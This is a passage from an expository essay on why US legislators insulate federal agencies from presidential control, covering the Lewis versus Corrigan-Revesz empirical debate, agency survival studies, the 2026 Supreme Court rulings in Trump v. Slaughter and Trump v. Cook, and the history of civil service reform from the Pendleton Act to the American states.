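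The CFPB is harder for the first step of the argument to explain, because Congress created it under a president of its own party, as it did the Federal Trade Commission in 1914. Only the second step, in which legislators look ahead to later presidents, can explain such agencies, and approval ratings are a crude measure of their expectations. When a president is popular, Congress should expect his party to keep the White House, which should lead an opposition Congress to insulate agencies more and a friendly one to insulate them less. Popularity may also help a president get his way in bargaining, whichever party controls Congress.

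### The challenge from Corrigan and Revesz

Corrigan and Revesz (2017), in *The Genesis of Independent Agencies*, thought that Lewis's book had serious flaws and that lawyers had misread it. Using Lewis's estimates, they concluded that for four of the five indicators, divided government would make insulation more likely only if the House majority were larger than any realistic one. Under almost all plausible conditions, they argued, the results meant the opposite of what lawyers had concluded.

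Corrigan and Revesz then built their own dataset of 68 agencies that Congress created by statute between 1887 and 2015. All still existed in 2015 and had the powers that administrative lawyers care about most, such as writing rules and deciding cases. Congress was less likely to insulate an agency when the president was popular. When the president's opponents controlled the Senate, a larger majority made insulation more likely. For a Senate majority of a given size, insulation was less likely if the president's party held it. Changes in the House had no comparable effect. The article's abstract reverses the result for the president's party in the Senate, but Corrigan and Revesz's summary for The Regulatory Review, *An Empirical Analysis of the Establishment of Independent Agencies*, and Lewis's reading of their estimates both give it as stated here.

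Corrigan and Revesz suggested that the Senate might matter more because of its supermajority rule for ending debate or its power to confirm appointees. The debate rule doesn't fit well with data that begin in 1887, because the Senate had no procedure for ending debate until 1917 and then required two-thirds of senators, instead of 60, until 1975. Confirmation seems the better explanation, because senators gain more from vetting an agency's leaders if the president cannot replace those leaders at will.

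Party control still explained little of the variation between agencies, so Corrigan and Revesz recommended detailed case studies alongside the statistics. Their example was the CFPB's unusual funding. Elizabeth Warren had campaigned for it before she became a senator, and data on party majorities do not capture that kind of individual advocacy.

### What Lewis conceded and disputed

Lewis replied in *Disentangling Whether Divided Government Increases the Probability of Insulation in Agency Design*. He accepted that the book had confused fixed terms with removal protection, which he should have examined directly. He also agreed that a proper test must record which side controls each chamber. In the period he studied, however, the House had never sided with the president during divided government, so the size of its majority was still a reasonable measure of the opposition's strength.

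He rejected the claim that no realistic majority was large enough to turn the effect positive. On his figures, about a fifth of the cases had majorities above that point. When he used Senate majorities instead and left out 1981 to 1986, when Republicans held the Senate under President Reagan and Democrats held the House, the effect turned positive at about 60 or 61 percent of the seats. Adding those six years gave mixed results, and they contributed only eight statutory agencies.

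Lewis also disclosed a weakness that his critics had not raised. The book had presented its predictions without margins of error. Once he added them, he could not rule out that divided government had no effect on four of the five indicators. He noted that the estimates were all in the same direction. This offers some reassurance, but less than five independent tests would, because the indicators overlap, and an agency with a board usually has fixed terms as well.

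Lewis objected most strongly to the list of 68 agencies. Congress had included some form of insulation in 53 of them, or 78 percent, although about 90 percent of federal employees work in executive departments. The list left out agencies that presidents and department heads had created by order, most bureaus within larger bodies, such as the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the Forest Service, and every agency that had closed before 2015. All three omissions mainly removed uninsulated agencies. Lewis argued that this would make the effect of divided government look smaller than it is.

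Whether he is right depends on which agencies are missing. Suppose the government sets up 100 agencies under unified government, 20 of them insulated, and 100 under divided government, 40 of them insulated. On a list that included all the insulated agencies but only one in ten of the others, 71 percent of the agencies set up under unified government would be insulated, compared with 87 percent under divided government. The gap would shrink from 20 points to 16, but a researcher who compared odds would get the same result as with the full data, because the odds of insulation would still be 2.7 times as high under divided government.

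The bias becomes serious if the list omits a larger share of uninsulated agencies from one kind of government than from the other. Howell and Lewis (2002), in *Agencies by Presidential Design*, found some evidence that presidents are more likely to create agencies on their own under unified government, so a list of statutes probably omits a larger share from those years. If it included one in ten uninsulated agencies from unified government and two in ten from divided government, the odds would be only 1.3 times as high.

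Corrigan and Revesz could answer that a claim about what Congress does should rest on what Congress enacts. Lewis replies that Congress often gets an ordinary executive agency by giving a department a new task and letting it set up the office. Leaving those offices out omits cases in which Congress chose not to insulate. He had also run his own model on statutory agencies alone and found a similar pattern.

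### When an agency begins

Lewis also thought the new dataset had some wrong start dates. It dated the Department of Labor from 1977 and the Department of Veterans Affairs from 1958, although both had existed for decades by then. It gave 2001 for the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created in late 2002. A wrong date can match an agency with the wrong Congress and president.

The Social Security Administration shows how much the choice of date can matter. Lewis objected to its listed date of 1995 because the agency goes back to the 1930s. But Congress made it a separate agency and gave its head removal protection in a law of August 1994, when Democrats held the presidency and both chambers. The change took effect in March 1995, after Republicans had won Congress. The insulation therefore counts as a product of unified government if it is dated to the law's passage, but of divided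 government if it is dated to when the law took effect. The 1930s date would be no better, because the protection did not exist then.

The Interstate Commerce Commission is often called the first independent agency. *The Surprising Origins of the Interstate Commerce Commission* (Beermann 2017), a review of research by Jed Shugerman, reports that the commission began inside the Interior Department and gained its independence through later laws. A dataset with one row per agency has to assign a single date to this series of decisions. Recording the date of each insulating feature would show when legislators choose insulation better than recording the date the agency was created.

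### How far apart the two sides are

The two sides' estimates are fairly close, despite the tone of the exchange. Neither side now defends the simple claim that divided government leads to insulated agencies, but both find more insulation when the president's opponents have a large majority in the Senate. Lewis points out that, by Corrigan and Revesz's own figures, the chance of a given insulating feature rises by 25 to 36 percentage points, from about a third, when that majority grows from 50 to 60 percent.

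Corrigan and Revesz disagree with Lewis about how large the effect of politics is. They stress how much variation it leaves unexplained, while he stresses that it can double the chance of insulation. Both can be right, because if a factor raises the chance from one in three to two in three, someone who uses it alone to predict each agency's design will still be wrong a third of the time.

### Agencies that presidents create by themselves

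Howell and Lewis counted 425 agencies created between 1946 and 1995, only 180 of them by legislation. Presidents and their appointees created the other 245, mostly through orders from department heads. The 245 included the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency.

Presidents gave up very little control over the agencies they created. None of the agencies that began with an executive or departmental order had fixed terms for their leaders, and only three of the 30 that began with a reorganisation plan did, compared with about a third of those that Congress created. Congress restricted who could lead an agency in about 40 percent of its statutes, while presidents did so for 8 percent of the agencies they created. Presidents also usually placed new agencies close to the presidency. Some 84 percent of agencies that began with a departmental order were in the cabinet departments,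 whereas 56 percent of statutory agencies were in the departments or the Executive Office of the President.

Some of this contrast follows from the law. If a president set fixed terms by order, that president or the next could revoke the order, so the terms would not protect anyone for long. The figures on location and qualifications are better evidence of what presidents want, since presidents could easily have chosen otherwise.

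Congress can refuse to fund an agency it dislikes, but the agency may already have staff and supporters by the time Congress considers the question. President Kennedy created the Peace Corps by executive order in 1961, after Republicans had rejected the idea as a "juvenile experiment". When Congress took up a bill to establish the Peace Corps by statute, the agency already had 362 employees in Washington and 600 volunteers in eight countries.

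Presidents created agencies on their own more often when Congress was divided. Howell and Lewis measured division by how far apart members' voting records were, within each chamber and between the two. Moving from a fairly united Congress to a fairly divided one raised the chance that a new agency came from the executive branch by 10 percent on one version of the measure and by 18 percent on another. Presidents acted alone less often under divided party control, perhaps because an opposition Congress is less willing to pay for what the president sets up. This result was weaker when they looked at the number of agencies created per year.

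These findings bear on Lewis's negative result for small majorities. A Congress that cannot agree may not only lose the argument over one agency's structure but also pass no law at all, in which case the president can create an agency by order and keep it under his control. A study confined to statutes would miss agencies created this way.

### Measuring the fear of losing power

Current party control only indirectly indicates what legislators expect in the future. Wood and Bohte (2004), in *Political Transaction Costs and the Politics of Administrative Design*, tried to measure those expectations more directly. Like Moe, they expected a coalition that fears later interference to protect an agency more. Using 141 agencies that Congress created between 1879 and 1988, they tested four influences: conflict between the president and Congress, conflict within the coalition, electoral turnover,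 and how far one party dominated. All four significantly affected the agencies' design, including their structure, procedures, and monitoring.

That is useful support for Moe, because turnover is close to what he meant by political uncertainty and the study covers more than the top of the agency. Like other lists of statutes, however, the study records only an agency's original design, and it shows what Congress wrote but not who in Congress asked for it.

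Turnover across the whole government may also be the wrong thing to measure. Control of Congress can change without affecting a policy that both parties support, and a policy can come under threat while the same party stays in office. In *Issue-Specific Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation in US Federal Agencies*, Lavertu (2013) argued that existing models made conflicting predictions partly for this reason, and that researchers should look at the politics of particular issues. In our river example, the clean-water coalition cares about the chance that people who want dirtier water will take over, which may be quite different from the chance that its party will lose.

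Lavertu's *Public Attention and Statutory Delegation of Executive-Branch Policymaking Discretion* concerns another kind of risk. Politicians tend to interfere with an agency when the public is paying attention to its issue, so a coalition may want to insulate a policy that is likely to attract attention later, even if it attracts none now. Lavertu's results, from major laws and agency designs in the second half of the twentieth century, were consistent with this. They suggest that coalitions guard against such interference as well as against losing elections.

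The most direct evidence on motive comes from an experiment in *Strategic Delegation*, in which Mona Vakilifathi asked American state legislators and their staff how they would assign a programme, with and without uncertainty about the next election. Uncertainty made respondents more likely to choose an independent agency and to divide the programme among several agencies. The same people answered under both conditions, so differences between cautious and confident legislators could not explain the result.

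This is better causal evidence than any count of statutes, but an imaginary programme has no president threatening a veto and no opponents demanding changes. People who see both versions of a question may also guess what the researcher expects. The preference for several agencies is interesting because opponents may ask for the same thing to weaken a programme.

### Which predictions the evidence supports

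The best-supported prediction is Moe's claim that presidents prefer agencies they can direct. The evidence comes from hundreds of cases, and agencies that presidents created differ widely from those that Congress created, even on features that the law left presidents free to choose.

There is moderate evidence that Congress insulates agencies from presidents it opposes, but only when the president's opponents in Congress are strong enough to impose a design. This condition is easy to overlook in the two-period example, where any coalition that wants insulation can choose it. The estimates are imprecise, and the main datasets either end in 1997 or omit most agencies.

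Political uncertainty probably matters too. Legislators responded to it in an experiment, and electoral turnover helps predict the design of real agencies. But researchers have had trouble separating fear of future opponents from disagreement with the current president, because the two often rise together. The most informative cases would be agencies that a unified government creates when it expects to lose power. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is one such agency and was heavily insulated, but one case is not enough to separate the two motives.

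Few studies have directly tested De Figueiredo's more specific prediction that only groups with weak prospects of governing will insulate their agencies. Large datasets record which party held each chamber, but rarely which group wanted the agency or how often that group could expect to govern. Moe's claim about compromise is even harder to test with such data. Any dataset would code OSHA's separate review commission as an insulated body, without recording that it came from a deal with the programme's critics.

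Recent research focuses more on the effects of insulation than on when legislators choose it, but it affects how we read the older tests. ProMarket's *Agency Independence* describes work by Cree Jones, Tyler Lindley and Thomas Smith, who found that limits on removal had surprisingly little effect on agencies' behaviour for most of their history and became much more important as the parties polarised. If legislators in 1950 knew that these limits had little effect, they had less reason to fight over them than legislators in 2010, and a study that pools both periods would understate how much the fear of opponents matters today. ProMarket also reports Brian Feinstein and Daniel Hemel's finding that stock markets put a real value on insulation from the president.

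The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which stripped independent agencies of removal protection, allows a new test of the theory. Coalitions that fear a hostile president can no longer rely on that device, which lawyers have counted for decades. If the theory is right, they should instead write more detailed statutes and seek funding that does not depend on an annual vote. If they stop insulating agencies altogether, earlier coalitions may have chosen removal protection more out of legal habit than calculation.

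## How long insulated structures last

Insulating an agency isn't worthwhile for a coalition if its opponents can remove the insulation once they win. Moe assumed that they usually cannot, as did McCubbins and colleagues, because new laws are hard to pass. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, objected that coalitions insulate agencies because they fear new majorities, and a new majority can pass new laws. He tested whether insulated agencies last longer than others, which nobody had done before.

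### Which agencies survive

Lewis listed 423 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By 1997, 250 of them (59 percent) had closed or changed so much that the official government manual counted them as ended. The median agency had lasted ten years.

He recorded whether each agency had any of five features that limit a president's influence, and estimated

ln(years survived) = constant + b₁ × feature 1 + … + b₅ × feature 5 + controls + error.

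Lifespan is measured in log years, so a feature with weight b multiplies an agency's typical lifespan by e^b. The controls include what the agency does, whether a board runs it and whether the government was divided when it began. For agencies still open in 1997, the method uses only the fact that they had lasted at least until then.

| Feature | Weight | Typical lifespan, other things equal |
|---|---|---|
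| Created by statute | 0.49 | 1.6 times as long |
| Fixed terms for leaders | 0.43 | 1.5 times |
| Limit on members from one party | 1.16 | 3.2 times |
| Exempt from normal White House budget review | 1.41 | 4.1 times |
| Exempt from presidential reorganisation | 2.45 | 11.6 times |
| Run by a board or commission | −0.69 | half as long |

All five insulating features are associated with longer agency lives. An agency exempt from normal budget review had about a 60 percent chance of surviving fifty years, compared with 20 percent for others. Agencies with fixed terms had a 35 percent chance, compared with 25 percent for those without, but this was the least certain of the five results. The estimate for exemption from reorganisation is probably too high, as Lewis warned, because only one exempt agency in the data ever ended.

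A board by itself seems to shorten an agency's life. On these estimates, an agency with a board and fixed terms but no party limit would last about three-quarters as long as one with a single head, no fixed terms and no party limit. With a party limit added, the board-led agency would last about two and a half times as long as the single-headed one. Only 23 agencies had a party limit, though, so we should not rely on the exact figure.

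Lewis thought insulated agencies last partly because Congress likes them. If a president cannot easily redirect an agency, its policy should stay closer to what the median member of Congress wants, and that median changes more slowly than presidents do. His best evidence is that agencies with fixed terms or party limits tend to last longer, even though neither feature makes an agency legally harder to abolish. But he had no measure of the agencies' policies. An agency with loyal clients might also get strong insulation but survive because of the clients. Lewis controlled for the type of work each agency did, and acknowledged that a measure of client support would have been better.

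A second model supports Moe's view that the danger to an agency comes from its opponents gaining power. An agency's risk of ending in a given year was 65 percent higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office at its creation. The risk was also higher under unified government, when opponents find it easiest to pass a law.

An agency's supporters can still get what they want when it closes. When the government created the Drug Enforcement Administration, it closed four smaller narcotics agencies, and people who wanted tougher enforcement got a stronger agency. The government nearly always moves a closed agency's work elsewhere. Lewis therefore measured the lifespan of structures, which a coalition makes concessions to get, rather than that of programmes.

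### How the risk changes with age

The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1967 that an agency becomes safer with age because it has had time to win over clients. Theories of structural choice suggest instead that an agency is safest when new, while its creators are still in office to protect it, and becomes more vulnerable as their coalition breaks up.

Carpenter and Lewis (2004) found in *Political Learning from Rare Events* that an agency's risk of termination rises at first, peaks about five years after the agency begins, and then falls, which fits neither pattern. In their explanation, politicians have reason to wait because closing an agency is costly and practically irreversible, and because most of what they learn about an agency comes from its rare public failures.

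Suppose a good agency fails publicly in one year out of twenty and a bad agency in one year out of five, and politicians think a new agency is equally likely to be either. A failure in the first year raises the chance that the agency is bad to 80 percent, and another in the second year raises it to 94 percent. If politicians will close an agency only when they are 90 percent sure it is bad, no agency closes in its first year. After ten years without a failure, the chance that the agency is bad falls to 15 percent, and two failures in a row would then raise it to only 74 percent.

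By the same reasoning, politicians should close fewer agencies when the deficit is high, because closure costs money at first, and the data support this. Yet politicians usually defend closures as a way to save money.

The five-year peak doesn't rule out Moe's account. Five years is long enough for at least one presidential election, and Carpenter and Lewis mention that a fading coalition followed by growing client support would produce a similar curve. In either case, an agency that survives its first decade has passed the years when it is most likely to be terminated.

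### Control without abolition

An agency can survive while its creators lose control of it. Susan Snyder and Barry Weingast found that presidents took about two years on average to gain control of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) through appointments. Lewis cites this result as a reason to doubt how much fixed terms protect agencies.

Neal Devins and David Lewis developed this point in *Not-So Independent Agencies* (2008). Staggered terms and party limits worked best when each party was ideologically mixed. A president's own appointees might disagree with him, and the members from the other party were not all committed opponents. As the parties polarised, presidents chose loyalists for their own party's seats, and opposition senators wanted loyalists in the others. A new president may therefore face a more hostile commission at first, but once vacancies give his party a majority,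 he can expect it to follow him. Although the commission looks the same from outside, its structure then gives the opposition a delay and a few dissenting votes.

The Federal Trade Commission shows how a structure's insulation can weaken. Its five commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms, and at first they chose their own chair. In 1950 President Truman used his reorganisation powers to transfer that choice to the president. The 1945 reorganisation law had protected the regulatory commissions' independence, but the 1949 law that Truman used did not.

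When President Trump returned to office in January 2025, the Federal Trade Commission had three Democrats and two Republicans. He named a Republican chair on his first day. President Biden's chair, Lina Khan, resigned a few weeks later, as former chairs customarily do, which left two members from each party. Trump would have a majority once the Senate confirmed his nominee for Khan's seat, which it did in April. In March, he fired both Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The dismissals gave him control only a few weeks early, but they also removed everyone on the commission likely to oppose him.

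### Humphrey's Executor

Trump told Slaughter and Bedoya their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He did not accuse them of anything the statute treated as grounds for removal. President Roosevelt had dismissed another FTC commissioner in much the same way in 1933.

That commissioner was William Humphrey, a Republican former congressman who had joined the FTC in 1925 and called it "an instrument of oppression". When he refused to resign, Roosevelt fired him without giving a legal cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary.

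In *Myers v. United States* (1926), a case about a postmaster, the Supreme Court held that presidents could remove executive officers at will. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), it unanimously made an exception for the FTC. The justices reasoned that the commission exercised no part of the president's executive power because it helped Congress by investigating and filling in the details of a law, and helped courts by hearing cases.

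Progressives had fought for this protection when they created the FTC to restrain business, but it helped people like Humphrey, whose aims were much further from theirs than Roosevelt's were. Removal protection suits a coalition best in the first years, when its own appointees hold the seats.

The ruling made it safer for Congress to give agencies power. Justice Neil Gorsuch recounts in his concurrence in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that broad grants of power to an agency had previously risked strengthening the president. After 1935 Congress created a series of protected commissions with wide authority to write rules and judge disputes.

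### The end of the exception

On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts argued that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president, that nobody could use it without subordinates, and that the president can answer for subordinates only if he can dismiss them. He relied heavily on a debate in 1789, when the first Congress set up the first departments. Congress dropped wording that would have granted the president the power to remove department heads, because supporters of that power thought the Constitution already gave it to him.

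The FTC enforces some 80 statutes, writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies for penalties that have run into billions of dollars. Roberts concluded that all of this is executive power. He responded to the argument that Congress had relied on the 1935 ruling when it designed dozens of agencies by calling this "precisely the problem". In his view, an agency insulated from the president ends up answering to Congress instead, which is nearly the same idea Lewis had used to explain why such agencies survive.

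Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, replied that the Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment. Parliament had often limited the English king's power to dismiss officials, and in Sotomayor's reading, the Congress of 1789 settled that presidents had a removal power without settling that Congress could never limit it. Congress and presidents had been creating protected commissions since 1887. The FTC of 1935 could already investigate, make rules and bring enforcement actions. If Congress had since given it too much power, the Court could have struck out the extra powers and kept the removal protection.

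The majority has the stronger argument about the FTC's work, which is hard to call anything but executive. Whether this settles the case depends on what the first Congress decided about removal. Roberts argued that if removal is part of the executive power, Congress can no more restrict it than it can restrict pardons. But the first Congress was deciding whether presidents needed the Senate's consent to dismiss a department secretary, and it had little reason to consider a five-member commission with fixed terms.

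### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

The same day, in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the three dissenters to protect the central bank. In August 2025 Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of seven governors of the Federal Reserve, over an allegation that she had claimed two homes as her main residence on mortgage documents in 2021, before she took office. No president had tried to fire a governor before in the bank's 111 years. Cook's fourteen-year term runs to 2038, and the statute allows removal only "for cause".

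The Court let Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continues. It held that judges can review a president's reasons for removing a governor, that cause for removal must be substantial, and that the governor must first have notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. A social media post demanding Cook's resignation did not meet that last requirement. Trump may still try to remove her again with a proper procedure.

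The reason for treating the bank differently is historical. The First Bank of the United States, chartered in 1791, answered to private shareholders, and presidents appointed only five of the 25 directors of the Second Bank, chartered in 1816. Alexander Hamilton had argued that people would not trust a bank they suspected politicians of using, which is essentially the credible commitment argument for central bank independence. Roberts concluded that the founding generation saw no conflict between independent monetary policy and the president's power.

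The distinction is a bit awkward, because the Federal Reserve also writes and enforces rules for commercial banks, work that looks much like the FTC's. Justice Clarence Thomas, who would have held the governors' protection unconstitutional, objected that the early banks did not regulate anyone. The majority upheld the Federal Reserve's existing enforcement powers, but said in a footnote that it was not suggesting Congress could give the bank new regulatory powers remote from monetary policy. The law firm Jones Day noted in *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) that important questions remain about how much executive power the bank can exercise.

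The Second Bank's charter lasted only twenty years, so President Jackson could end the bank by vetoing an extension in 1832. When a structure has an expiry date, its opponents can end it by using a veto point to block renewal.

### The other commissions

Trump removed officials at other agencies before the Court ruled. In early 2025 he dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the NLRB and Cathy Harris from the board that hears federal employees' appeals. ABC News' *Supreme Court allows Trump firing of FTC commissioner* reported that the Court passed over both of their appeals and seemed to be using Slaughter's case to settle the question for more than 50 agencies and corporations. Trump also removed Democrats from the bodies that oversee credit unions, nuclear power, railways, job discrimination and consumer products.

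The dismissals stopped some of these bodies from working. The NLRB needs three members to decide a case and had only two after Wilcox left. It could not rule on disputes between unions and employers until the Senate confirmed new members in December 2025.

The party limits are still law, but they do not require a president to fill the seats his own party cannot hold. At the time of the ruling, the FTC had two commissioners and three empty seats. In Lewis's data it would count as a surviving, insulated agency, with a party limit and fixed terms.

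Vacancies matter less where the president can now direct the remaining members. In 2025 Trump ordered many independent agencies to submit their important rules to the White House review that had long applied to executive agencies. A commissioner who resists can expect dismissal. Sotomayor predicted that "chaos will follow", according to the ABA Journal, and said the ruling would upset the structure of agencies including those that regulate broadcasting and the stock market.

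### A bargain that a court can rewrite

In Moe's theory, repeal is the main threat to an agency's structure, but the FTC's opponents needed no new law, only a president willing to break the existing one and a majority of the justices, three of whom Trump had appointed in his first term. Court appointments take far longer than a bill to have an effect, but they can undo many bargains at once.

The Court also left in place the powers that Congress had given the commissions along with their independence from the president. Gorsuch asked whether Congress would have given these agencies so much power if it had known that presidents would control them. The evidence suggests that it often would not have, although Congress has given similar power to executive agencies too. Any president is likely to veto a bill that takes the powers back, so the same veto points that protected the commissions from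 repeal now help presidents keep control of them.

In the earlier two-period example, the coalition loses 0.09 in each period with an insulated agency whose staff are at 0.3, and loses 1 with a responsive agency when its opponents govern. Suppose the opponents have an even chance of winning, and a court removes the insulation before the second period. The coalition's expected loss is then 0.09 plus 0.5, or 0.59. With a responsive agency from the start, the expected loss would have been only 0.5, because the coalition would have avoided the first-period loss from insulation.

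If a court will remove the insulation with probability s, the coalition should insulate only when its chance of losing power is above d²(2 − s)/(1 − s), where d is the distance between the staff's aims and the coalition's. With d at 0.3, this threshold is 0.18 if s is 0, 0.27 if s is 0.5 and 0.99 if s is 0.9. A coalition that doubts a device will survive in court should therefore stop using it long before a court rules against it.

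The majority in the Supreme Court's FTC ruling said Congress may still create bodies that only help it with its own work, and did not rule on specialised courts such as the Tax Court. A clean-water coalition could have hydrologists who work for Congress publish the river's pollution levels, and send disputes over fines to a specialised court. A president could dismiss the official who sets the pollution limit, but could not so easily hide the readings or decide the cases. Dividing the work this way would slow the regulator. It also resembles what opponents of workplace safety regulation asked for, so it may be hard to tell whether a future agency's structure was meant to protect it or to sabotage it.

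### Whether removal protection ever mattered

One response is that the Court has taken away very little. The Federal Election Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission have no explicit removal protection, yet Gorsuch notes that both were generally independent in practice until 2026. Presidents could already choose most chairs and usually win a majority within a couple of years. Of the five insulating features in Lewis's data, fixed terms have the weakest link with agency survival. Jones, Lindley and Smith similarly find that limits on removal had little effect for most of the limits' history.

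The securities commission is weaker evidence than it looks. Judges assumed that its members had the usual protection against removal, so presidents had reason to expect a lawsuit if they fired one. The commission's independence may therefore have come from the 1935 ruling, even though the statute did not provide for it. Lewis's result concerns whether an agency survives, and a president who can direct an agency has less reason to close it. He also measured fixed terms, which do not stop a president from dismissing officials who lack removal protection.

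Dismissals would be rare whether removal protection worked or was unimportant. Presidents rarely tested it between 1935 and 2025, and commissioners who knew they were safe had less reason to anticipate what the White House wanted. The protection probably made the most difference for the president's own appointees. Before the ruling, a president could choose loyal commissioners but could not lawfully fire one who later disagreed with him about a merger or a broadcaster's licence. Now he can, and all commissioners know this when they vote.

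## Civil service tenure as protection left by departing governments

The Supreme Court's ruling on the Federal Trade Commission concerned the people who run agencies. Most of the roughly two million employees below them have civil service tenure. Like other forms of insulation, tenure makes the most sense for a government that expects to lose office.

Suppose the clean-water coalition has given 200 jobs at the river regulator to its supporters. It can fire them at will, so they campaign for it at every election. If the factories' allies win, they will replace all 200 with their own supporters, who will campaign for them in turn. By granting tenure shortly before it leaves office, the coalition denies its opponents those jobs and keeps in place inspectors who want a clean river. The inspectors no longer have to campaign for the coalition, but it would soon have lost their help anyway.

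### When a party gives up patronage

Ting, Snyder and colleagues (2012), in *Elections and Reform*, model the part of this argument about jobs. An officeholder cares about the party's next two candidates and chooses between a spoils system and a civil service. Under spoils, the governing party gives benefits to its supporters, and its experienced staff deliver more than a machine the other party would have to build from scratch. A civil service treats all voters alike, so neither party gains votes from it. The choice binds the next government, and nobody can return to spoils after a reform.

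As a simplified example, suppose patronage adds 10 percentage points to the governing party's chance of winning, and without it each party has an even chance in a typical election. If the party has a 30 percent chance of winning the coming election with patronage, it can expect 0.76 wins over the next two elections by keeping patronage and 0.70 by ending it. If its chance is only 5 percent, it can expect 0.46 wins by keeping patronage and 0.50 by ending it. In that case, the party gives up a nearly hopeless election so that the winner cannot use patronage in the next one. With these numbers, ending patronage makes sense only if the party's chance of winning the coming election with it is below about 8 percent.

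In the full model, too, a party never gives up patronage if it could still win the coming election without it. Ting and colleagues think reform would be more likely if it also let a party lock in its existing staff. Ash, Morelli and Vannoni (2020) report in *Divided Government, Delegation, and Civil Service Reform* that Anirudh Ruhil and Pedro Camões made that point about American states in *What Lies Beneath* (2003).

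### The Pendleton Act

By the 1880s, federal jobs went mainly to people with political connections, and the parties expected something in return. In Virginia in 1882, local politicians required civil servants to hand over 5 percent of their salaries.

In July 1881 a disappointed job seeker shot President Garfield, who died that September. George Pendleton, a Democratic senator from Ohio, had a reform bill ready, but Congress did little with it for a year. In November 1882 the Republicans lost the House and had reason to fear losing the presidency in 1884, which they did. The outgoing Congress met again in December and passed the bill within weeks, by 38 votes to 5 in the Senate and 155 to 47 in the House. Most of the votes against it came from Democrats, including Joseph Brown of Georgia, who proposed renaming it a bill to keep Republicans in office.

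The Pendleton Act required competitive examinations for new appointments to about 14,000 of some 130,000 federal jobs, but people already in the covered jobs kept them. The covered jobs were mostly for clerks in Washington and staff in the larger post offices and customs houses.

The act protected these employees less than is commonly believed. According to the Office of Personnel Management's *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), it barred officials from dismissing them for refusing to do political work, but officials could otherwise dismiss them at will. Its drafters thought this was enough, because a new government gains little by firing a clerk if it cannot give the job to a supporter. Congress did not require a stated cause and written notice for dismissals until 1912, and veterans gained a right of appeal in 1944.

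The timing fits both the theory that Republicans were protecting themselves and the view that they were responding to voters. Reformers had campaigned against patronage in 1882, so Republicans learned from that year's election that they might lose office and that the public wanted reform. Garfield's murder clearly helped the reformers, but it doesn't explain why Congress waited until after the election.

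Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap offered a different explanation in their 1994 book on the federal civil service. As Ting and colleagues summarise it, politicians found patronage workers harder to supervise as the government grew, and some voters cared about the quality of government services. The federal workforce nearly doubled, from 51,000 in 1871 to 100,000 in 1881. A congressman could check whether five village postmasters were doing their political and postal work, but he could not check hundreds of clerks in a city post office.

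The burden of supervising patronage explains better than fear of defeat why the act began with large offices. The Manhattan Institute's *Radical Civil Service Reform Is Not Radical* adds that businesses dependent on the mail and customs demanded reform, and that congressmen with a large post office or customs house in their district were more likely to vote for the act. But large offices also had the most jobs for an incoming party to take, so the voting pattern does not rule out self-protection. The burden of supervision had been growing for years, which can explain why politicians valued patronage less by the 1880s. The election helps explain why they acted that winter.

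### Protecting people already in their jobs

The Pendleton Act let presidents extend its coverage by order, and several did so shortly before leaving office. After losing the 1888 election, President Cleveland extended coverage to more than 5,000 jobs in the railway mail service, which Democrats had been filling since 1885. His order was due to take effect in March 1889, just after Benjamin Harrison took office. Harrison postponed it until May, and his officials used the extra weeks to replace many of the Democrats with Republicans, whom the order then protected.

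In 1896, the last year of his second term, Cleveland added about 30,000 more posts to the merit system. President McKinley removed several thousand in 1899. President Taft added about 36,000 small-town postmasters in October 1912, weeks before an election he was likely to lose. His successor, President Wilson, kept those posts under the system but made most of the sitting postmasters compete for them in open examinations.

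New presidents often withdrew some of the protection their predecessors had given individual appointees, but they usually left the posts themselves under the merit system. By 1900 the system covered almost half of the federal civil service, according to Ash and colleagues. A new president could fill posts with supporters first and protect them later, so each party could benefit from extending the system while in office, even though neither wanted to protect the other's appointees.

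### American states and cities

State governments were slow to follow, and only nine had a general civil service law by 1936. Most still ran on patronage in the early 1950s, so a scandal in Washington cannot explain much of what the states did. From 1940 the federal government required merit systems in state agencies that received certain welfare grants, but most states made only partial reforms in response.

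Ting and colleagues tested whether states adopted general laws when the governing party was getting weaker. They looked at states where one party had fully controlled the legislature for at least 60 percent of the election periods in the twenty years before reform. They measured the party's strength by its share of the presidential vote, because patronage might inflate its vote in state elections. The average share fell from 58 to 54 percent over the twenty years before reform and showed no clear trend afterward. Support also fell before reform in states where the dominant party still held both the legislature and the governorship, so these parties acted before they had lost power.

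In a similar comparison of 122 cities that reformed before 1940, the dominant party's vote fell sharply in the six years before reform. Seven states weakened or repealed an early civil service law. Kansas refused to fund its system, Tennessee's governor granted broad exemptions, and Arkansas and New Mexico repealed their laws within two years. On average, the dominant party's support was almost ten points higher when these states rolled back reform than when they introduced it.

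In Michigan, an ordinary state law gave civil servants little protection. Republicans lost the legislature in 1932 after controlling it for four decades, and turnover among state employees rose from 11.3 percent in the year before that election to 22.9 percent in the Democrats' first year in office. The Democrats passed a civil service law in 1937 and lost the governorship the next year. Republicans gutted the law in 1939, and in 1940 voters put a stronger system into the state constitution, where legislators could not repeal it.

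These patterns support the general idea better than they support the model. The model requires a party to face almost certain defeat, and a party with 54 percent of the presidential vote does not. Ting and colleagues plot averages over time without comparing them with states that kept patronage. They also leave it to later research to test their explanation directly against rising incomes and larger workforces.

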